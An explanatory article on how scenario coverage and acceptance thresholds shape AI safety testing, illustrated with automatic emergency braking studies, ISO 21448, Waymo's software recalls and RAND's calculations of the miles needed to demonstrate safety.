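# Incomplete Scenario Coverage and the Choice of Acceptance Thresholds in Testing AI Systems

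## What test coverage and acceptance thresholds mean

Before an AI system goes into use, the developer, a regulator or an outside laboratory usually runs it through a set of trials and measures how well it does. The system passes if its results reach values chosen beforehand. Driver-assistance systems, aircraft software, diagnostic tools and large language models all go through some version of this procedure. Whether a system passes depends on which situations the testers choose and what score counts as good enough.

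The tests may leave out situations that the system will later encounter. The pass mark may be too loose, taken from another system, or barely related to the harm that people want to prevent. In either case, a system can pass every test without anyone cheating and still be dangerous.

The example for all the terms is a car that must brake by itself when a pedestrian walks into its path. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that nearly every new vehicle up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States already has automatic emergency braking. The amended US rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to have a version that brakes for pedestrians.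 Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the regulator proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its administrator's reason was that the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

### Scenarios, test suites and coverage

An operating scenario is a situation the system may meet in use, made up of the setting, the other actors and how events unfold. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, in light rain, while the car approaches at 40 km/h. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which links several scenes through actions and events. A snapshot of a woman at the kerb could therefore belong to a scenario in which she waits or to one in which she walks into the road.

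The maker also states the conditions in which the system should work, such as roads, weather and speeds. Engineers call these the operational design domain, or ODD. For the braking car, the ODD might be paved roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, day or night, and no snow. An enormous number of scenarios still fit these conditions. Night driving, for example, includes every kind of street lighting and everything a pedestrian might wear.

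The test suite is the full set of tests a system goes through before a decision about its use. Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios that the suite tests. If a laboratory lists 40 pedestrian scenarios and runs 38 of them, coverage is 95%, but that figure doesn't show whether those 40 were the right ones to list.

Clothing shows how a list of test scenarios can be incomplete. In the standard IIHS test, the child and adult dummies both wear black shirts and blue pants. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, and varied its clothes and the crosswalk lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, patterned like those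 on road workers' clothing, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow under any lighting. IIHS had earlier given the CR-V an "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

This was a small study, and the 84% and 88% depend on the outfits and lights the researchers picked, so they are not estimates of how often these cars hit people. But the strips are a clear example of a triggering condition, which is a feature of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour even though nothing in the car is broken.

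### Why nobody can list everything

Suppose the engineers decide to test every combination. They list ten factors: street lighting, weather, road surface, the car's speed, the pedestrian's size, clothing, walking speed and direction, whatever blocks the view, and the background. They give each one five values, which makes 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations. Running one test a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

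Five values per factor is also very coarse. The count leaves out timing, and a pedestrian who steps out 1.2 seconds before the car arrives poses a different problem from one who steps out 1.5 seconds before. An eleventh factor, also with five values, would multiply the total by five again.

The engineers could instead vary one factor at a time, which takes only 41 tests, but this assumes that the effect of one factor does not depend on the others. The clothing study contradicts this. With no street lighting, the Honda did not react to the dummy in white clothes. It slowed by 95% on average with 10 lux of light on the crosswalk (lux measures illumination), but by only 62% with 20 lux. In the dark, the Mazda did better when the dummy wore a reflective jacket than when it wore black clothing, but at 20 lux it did worse with the jacket.

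The usual compromise is combinatorial testing, which covers every pair or every triple of values instead of every complete combination. Ten factors with five values each produce 1,125 pairs of values, and since a single test covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate the measure with a dataset of four animals (orca, wolf, otter and owl) and three two-valued features (hair or no hair, live birth or not, and ocean or woods). The animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so pairwise coverage is 83%. One of the two missing pairs is hair without live birth, which occurs in the platypus even though it may look like a gap not worth filling.

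Pairwise coverage still counts only the features on the list. Lanus and Freeman point out that testers may not know in advance which conditions affect an AI system, and that leaving out an important feature makes the coverage figure misleading. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that this difficulty arises because people use machine learning to build systems for open, changing environments, which are hard to analyze systematically. Waymo later had the same problem with stopped school buses, which led it to recall its driverless cars' software. Listed scenarios can also contain mistakes. The 2024 Federal Register notice corrected an error in the US test with a pedestrian hidden from view.

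Testers therefore distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what its use requires. A car that brakes for every dummy in the specification passes verification. But if the specification includes only dummies in dark clothes, the car may still not brake for a road worker in bright clothes, and would then fail validation.

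### Metrics and two kinds of threshold

A performance metric is a measurement used to represent how well a system works. For the braking car, it could be recall, which ISO/IEC's (2020) technical report on testing AI-based systems defines as the proportion of actual positives that the system predicted correctly. Here, that is the share of real pedestrians the car detects. The metric could also be the average reduction in speed, or the share of runs that end in a collision. The choice affects the verdict, because a car that slows from 25 mph to 4 mph before bumping the dummy nearly succeeds on speed reduction but clearly fails on collisions.

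The acceptance threshold is the value the metric must reach for the system to pass, such as a recall of at least 99%. It differs from a decision threshold, which is a setting inside the running car. The detector gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a person, and the car brakes if the score exceeds, say, 0.7. Lowering that setting to 0.5 makes the car brake for more pedestrians, but also for more shadows. Changing the acceptance threshold affects which cars are approved, not how any car behaves.

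Decision thresholds and acceptance thresholds interact, because developers can tune the first until the system meets the second. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, study a detector that works on laser scans and discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a set value. Their performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those that remain. Discarding more detections makes the target easier to meet, but some of those discarded are correct, and the vehicle's planning software then receives no detection for a real car. An acceptance threshold for one kind of error therefore needs to be paired with one for the opposite kind.

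### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the requirement is that the car fails to brake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. How many encounters in a row must it handle without a failure before anyone can believe it meets the requirement?

Let *p* be the probability of failure in one encounter. The car gets through one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent encounters with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* really were as high as 1 in 1,000, a clean run would be luck, and the tester wants such luck to have a probability of at most 5%:

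(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001 this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 encounters without a failure. This is the zero-failure bound. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, and the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, the "rule of three". The 95% confidence means that a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters or more often will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car that passed has a 95% probability of being safe.

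The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the test cases are independent, meaning that their outcomes do not depend on one another. Successive video frames are far from independent. Patel and Jung note that neighbouring annotated frames in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. The dataset's validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recorded scenes. By the rule of three, 6,019 independent trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.05%, while 150 would support only a bound of 2%.

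A system that fails even once does not pass this test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending the test after a failure raises the chance of passing an unsafe system above the stated 5%, so the tester cannot make up for the failure that way. A plan that allows one failure from the outset needs about 4,744 encounters.

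A test can make two errors: passing an unsafe system or failing a safe one. The 2,995-encounter test often makes the second. A car that fails once in 2,000 encounters, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. Even a car ten times better than required fails the test about a quarter of the time. With a fixed number of tests, the tester can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Allowing a few failures, for example, passes more safe cars but also more unsafe ones. More testing reduces both errors but costs more.

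It is tempting to call the second error the harmless one. But IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, so keeping a good system off the road also injures people. (The usual names for the errors invite confusion. In the ISO/IEC report a "false positive" is a wrongly reported pass, while brake engineers use the term for braking at nothing.)

### What an average can hide

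Imagine that the car must detect 99% of pedestrians, and that the test suite produces these invented results:

| Scenario | Pedestrians tested | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 8,990 | 99.9% |
| Night, street lighting | 800 | 790 | 98.8% |
| Night, no lighting, reflective strips | 200 | 120 | 60.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% |

The car passes, but it misses two in five pedestrians in the third row, which accounts for 2% of the tests and 80 of the 100 misses.

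The 99% holds only for this mix of scenarios. The operating distribution is how often each kind of scenario occurs in real use, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in each scenario, weighted by that distribution. If the same car works near night-time road repairs, so that the third row makes up 20% of encounters and daylight only 70%, its average drops to about 92%. A threshold is meaningful only for the scenarios that were tested. The remedy is to require the system to meet the threshold in every scenario separately. Patel and Jung show that such a system meets the threshold under any mix of those scenarios, provided that the tests within each scenario resemble real use. This takes many more tests, because the zero-failure bound then applies to each row separately. Two hundred tests without a failure in the third row would support only the claim that the miss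 rate there is below 1.5%.

Real figures follow the same pattern. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a last-resort braking system caught all but 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions when the car ahead braked, but only 26,276 of 34,663 (76%) when something crossed the car's path. Pooling the two gives 95%, which describes neither situation. The designers had accepted misses to keep false alarms rare, and false alarms occurred in 1.1% of the harmless crossings. The 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes is also an average. IIHS found a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

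### ISO 21448: from acceptable risk to a test target

The car industry's standard for dangers of this kind is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns the hazards that remain when everything works as built but the specification or the technology is not good enough. An example is a working camera system that does not recognise a person wearing reflective strips. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software fault.

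ISO divides the pass mark into an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion concerns harm on the road and represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", for example no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. The validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The validation target serves as the acceptance threshold, since it is the figure that test results must reach.

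Betschinske and colleagues show how an acceptance criterion leads to a validation target, using the standard's example of emergency braking. The hazard is needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. The benchmark is how far human drivers travel per rear-end collision, calculated by dividing the total distance driven in a country by the number of these collisions. The acceptance criterion is that needless braking may occur no more often than human drivers have these collisions. Suppose the benchmark were one collision per million kilometres (an invented figure). The rule of three, applied to distance instead of trials, would then give a validation target at 95% confidence of −ln(0.05) times a million, or about 3 million kilometres without needless braking.

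Not every needless braking ends in a crash. If only one in ten did, the tolerable rate of needless braking would be ten times higher and the test distance would fall to 300,000 kilometres. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the standard's example takes such fractions too readily from field data. The fractions depend on the system, since one that operates only in traffic jams has other vehicles close by far more often than one that drives on empty roads.

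Engineers must also work through the chain separately for each hazard. A car with its emergency braking switched off would meet the target for needless braking, but it would not brake for pedestrians its driver failed to see. The distance driven counts as evidence only if the driving covers the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, and engineers must argue from their choice of routes that it does. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes splitting the overall criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario. This guards against the averaging problem, but only for classes that someone has identified.

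How strict this is in practice depends on the company. Putze and colleagues found that none of the standard's clauses on risk evaluation, triggering conditions or test strategy requires anyone to quantify risk, so a manufacturer may judge every risk qualitatively and still comply.

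## Waymo's recalls: road situations found after release

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company tests its cars on closed courses and in phases on public roads before it expands. Waymo still filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026, most of them because the cars mishandled situations they met in ordinary service.

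In the United States, a manufacturer issues a recall by notifying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, of a safety defect and a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it often files the notice after the repair. For example, the recall of 1,212 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 but covers software that predates a November 2024 release. Waymo's notices describe what its cars did wrong but include almost nothing about the tests the software had passed before release, so readers can only infer from the failures what those tests left out.

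### How a new release made cars drive past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas, where many of the incidents happened, must stop and stay stopped until the signals end.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version of its software that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this version had a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars also had an older feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo says that, starting with the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the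 school bus's red lights were still flashing.

Waymo did not explain why the new predictions had this effect. Perhaps the software now predicted that a stopped bus would pull away sooner than before, in which case a car stopped in front of it would be in its way.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the stop arm had folded back. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, possibly the same one. A driverless car came out of a side street to the right of a bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the bus's other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two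 million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo rolled it out between 5 and 17 November. Cars with the new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's recall notice of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. By then, the company knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

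### Why the tests may have missed it

A regression occurs when something that worked in one release fails in a later one. The usual defence is to rerun the old tests on every new version. Waymo had presumably tested its cars with school buses, and the August release had presumably passed, which would mean the tests did not detect the fault. The company does not describe the tests or their results in the recall notice.

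The tests may have ended too early. In Atlanta the car stopped at first. A test that records a pass as soon as the car stops would miss the fault, which would appear only if the test ran until the bus had folded its arm back in. In ISO 21448's terms, a car waiting in front of a school bus is only a scene, part of a scenario that may continue with the car driving off ten seconds later.

It is also possible that the engineers tested the two parts separately, judging the new prediction method by its accuracy and the priority-vehicle feature by whether cars got out of the way of buses. Each could do well on its own measure, because the failure required the new predictions, the old feature and a loading bus together.

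Combinatorial testing is supposed to catch failures of this kind, but testers usually apply it to features of the road, such as lighting and weather. Here two of the three contributing factors were in the software. Even a complete list of road scenarios would not include a change in the prediction method. Scenario coverage therefore applies only to the release that was tested. If a July version handles 3,000 stopped buses without a failure, the zero-failure bound supports a claim about that version. To extend the claim to an August version, testers have to argue that the change could not affect how the car treats buses, or else run the tests again. Running every test again for each release is expensive, but repeating only those that look related to the change could miss failures, because almost everything a car does depends on its predictions of what others will do.

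### Human drivers as the yardstick

When the Field Safety Committee ordered the hotfix, it also began an analysis of the "comparative safety risk". On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall. The notice doesn't give the human rate, the cars' rate, or any value below which Waymo would have thought a recall unnecessary. Every affected car already had the hotfix, so the comparison can't have determined whether to repair them. It probably helped Waymo decide whether the defect was serious enough to count as a safety defect, but this is an inference.

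The comparison has some merit. Human drivers also pass school buses, and if a driverless taxi does so less often than the drivers it replaces, children are better off with the taxi even if it has a fault. Waymo also pointed out that the sensors and software that detect people and avoid collisions kept working while a car drove past a bus.

The human rate is a weak pass mark, though. The law requires a driver to stop and makes no exception for drivers who are better than average. One driver's lapse is mostly limited to that driver, whereas thousands of cars shared Waymo's fault and would have kept repeating it until someone changed the code. A fair comparison must also count failures per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, NHTSA asked for the number of these encounters for each vehicle.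 It also asked for a description of every relevant test, with the values of the "measures, metrics and criteria" that Waymo used to assess safety, which were in effect its acceptance thresholds.

A stricter benchmark also requires more testing. Suppose human drivers pass one stopped bus in 100 (an invented figure). By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a failure would show at 95% confidence that the cars do better. If the tolerable rate were one in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 such encounters.

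### The remote operator's wrong answer

When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the recent software fixes were sufficient. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By early January, the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

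A Waymo passed another stopped school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed.

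The day was clear and dry, and the software had acted correctly until it received the operator's answer. The car could have passed a test on its own. The failure involved both the car and its operator, so they should be tested together.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of encounters in which the car asks for help, *e* the share of answers that wrongly tell it to go, and *s* the share of the remaining encounters in which the software passes the bus by its own mistake. If the car always follows the answer, the overall failure rate is

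*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

As a hypothetical example, if a car asks the operator for help in 5% of its encounters with stopped buses, and the operator wrongly tells it to proceed in 2% of those cases, the car will pass one stopped bus in 1,000 even if the software makes no errors of its own. If testers replace the operator with a script that always answers correctly, the operator's error rate *e* becomes zero, and no number of tests will reveal this failure.

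A better test would put real operators in front of the real prompt and video, with the workload of a normal shift. It would also include deliberate wrong answers, to find out whether anything else in the system prevents the car from acting on them. It is not obvious that a car that has stopped for a bus should move because of a single "No". Nearly six weeks before the incident, in the first question of its December letter, NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistance and the criteria the car or the operator uses to decide that the car may proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

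The incident also complicates the comparison with human drivers, because the Waymo did rather well relative to the traffic around it. Of the six vehicles that passed that bus, the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day the rollout of the software fix ended. The total is confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of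 the Austin incidents, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. The query is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

The fix may have reduced the number of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when the rollout of the fix ended. Almost a year has passed since then, with roughly four times as many school weeks, so about half of the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by three quarters. But Waymo's own statement makes a reduction that large less likely. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later ones all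 fell in the 19 weeks between 17 November and the end of March. If more than half of all the incidents happened in those weeks, the weekly number fell by at most slightly more than half, though the drop per car would be somewhat larger if the fleet grew. That would be a poor result for a fix that was supposed to remove the cause.

In the recall notice, Waymo did not explain how it had tested the hotfix, writing only that the rollout followed "successful validation". The fleet drew the 12 citations over about seven weeks and some 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. To show from road driving alone that the hotfix had lowered this rate, Waymo would have needed about 3.6 million miles without a citation, which is nearly two weeks of driving by the whole fleet, but the rollout began six days after the committee's decision. Waymo would have needed fewer miles if it also counted passes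 that drew no citation, since more frequent failures show up sooner. Still, the validation must have rested mostly on other evidence, presumably simulation, recordings of past encounters or staged tests with a bus.

Such tests can show that the known failure no longer occurs, which is closer to verification than to validation. The broader requirement is that cars stay stopped for school buses, whatever might cause them to move. A test aimed at the priority-vehicle feature would not have caught the January incident, in which an operator's answer set the car in motion. NHTSA has said it will look into the causes of the later incidents. If many of them resemble the one in January, the hotfix may have worked as designed while the cars continued to pass buses.

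### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep to drive through. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's software could detect floods, so evidently someone at Waymo had thought of them. The list of scenarios may have been incomplete, if nobody had tested deep water on a faster road. Or the pass mark may have been too lenient. If a test counted slowing down as an adequate response to water, the software could pass with the same behaviour that later led to the recall. We can't tell from the notice which it was.

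Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars drive. It did not change how the cars respond to water. Waymo had applied the remedy to every car by the end of the same day. Safety now depends on whether the weather controls and maps keep cars away from every flooded road, which also needs testing. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that a permanent remedy was still missing and required Waymo to file an amended report.

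### Freeway closures, three times over

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones and entered freeway lanes that were marked off for construction. No ramp sign was involved this time. In the recall notice, Waymo attributes this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo again stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

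In the first version of this notice, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised that the remedy would "enhance" the cars' performance around construction zones. According to the more specific amended version of July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that has entered a zone, so the remedy depends partly on how well the human operators perform. Neither version states how often a car may still enter a closed lane. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June.

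Another eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles on 19 November. It attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and said it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

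The sequence suggests that Waymo tested each remedy mainly against the closures that had prompted it: first ramp signs, then gaps between cones, then whatever was unusual about the autumn incidents. Freeway closures present many different scenarios because each road crew sets out its signs, cones and vehicles a little differently, and a fix that handles two scenarios may fail on a third. Statisticians can estimate, within limits, how many scenarios remain unseen. The incidents also came in clusters, and five cars making the same mistake in one city on one day are far from five independent samples. Similarly, a hundred clean trips past one closure are weak evidence that the cars will handle the next one.

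Before Waymo filed the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November. Besides the construction-zone incursions, it cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and, as Paoletto reports, pointed out that the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market as well, and had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

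Waymo and the DMV were looking at different performance metrics. Waymo emphasised that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, and it maintains that its cars crash far less than human drivers do. But its cars had entered closed lanes 11 times in under six weeks that autumn, in places where people work on foot next to the traffic. Counting entries gives earlier warning, since collisions with road workers may be rare even when entries are common.

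The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore has to show, without any new driverless trips on the state's freeways, that it has corrected them.

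### Police hand signals

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another for intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. According to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service Jiemian (界面新闻), the defect is that a car may stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. The recall concerned software older than a 17 September update, which Waymo finished installing on 6 November.

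Waymo's software apparently did not retain the officer's raised-hand signal as a human driver would after briefly losing sight of the officer, though the company has published little about the cause. As with the school buses, a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault.

### Sorting the gaps

The table assigns each case to one of four kinds of gap: a scenario missing from the tests, an interaction between features, a change between releases, or a fix that Waymo had not tested well enough.

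| Case | Kind of gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Change between releases, which exposed an interaction between features | Waymo's description |
| School-bus incidents after the hotfix | Possibly an inadequately tested fix | Inference; NHTSA's query is open |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Unlisted scenario (operator gives a wrong answer) | Inference |
| Flooded roads | Unlisted scenario, or a pass mark that accepted slowing down | Inference |
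| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Unlisted scenario | Inference |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Interaction between features, and possibly an unlisted scenario | Partly Waymo's description |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Inadequately tested fix | Inference |
| Police hand signals | Unlisted scenario (officer hidden from view) | Inference |

"Unlisted scenario" is the least certain of these labels. Waymo may have had ramp closures on its list and tested them with signs that were easier to recognise than those in Phoenix. It may also have seen some failures and accepted them as rare enough. A missing test and a loose acceptance threshold can produce the same incident, and distinguishing them would require the company's test records.

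One other investigation does not fit the table. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, suffered minor injuries. A child appearing from behind a parked vehicle is an obvious scenario to test, so Waymo had very likely tested it. Whether the car performed acceptably depends on how fast it was going, how soon it braked, and how much better a careful human driver could have done.

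## Proving safety by counting miles

Waymo defends its record mainly by saying that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. The obvious way to check such a claim is to count the cars' crashes in traffic and compare the rate with the human one. But human drivers cover enormous distances between serious crashes, so the cars must drive a great many miles to reveal a difference.

### How RAND arrived at billions of miles

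In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads and Americans drove about 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the time of the study, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had test-driven about 1.3 million miles.

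The first calculation is the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of trials. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet must drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

Estimating the death rate itself takes many more miles. If a fleet has *x* deaths, the 95% interval around that count is roughly *x* ± 1.96√*x*. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires 1.96/√*x* to equal 0.2, so *x* is (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

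The third calculation asks how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers. Let *H* be the human death rate and *λ* the fleet's true rate. The distance is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))<sup>2</sup>

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of showing that the fleet is safer, if it is, at 80%. If the fleet is 20% better than human drivers, *λ* is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and *n* is 11.3 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces *n* to 5 billion miles but lowers the chance of success to 50%. With the 0.842 included, a fleet that is just 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

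Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they take less driving:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

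Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before release. But the billions of miles in the last row depend heavily on the assumption that the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human one. If it were 80% below, a plan that tolerated up to two deaths would need about 580 million miles and would succeed 87% of the time.

Large differences in injuries also showed up early. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million driverless miles through October 2023 with a human benchmark. The driverless cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for the human benchmark, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20.

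### What Waymo's miles can settle

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
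|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. On city streets, Waymo's cars clearly have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. The result for serious injuries is also convincing, although it is based on three crashes.

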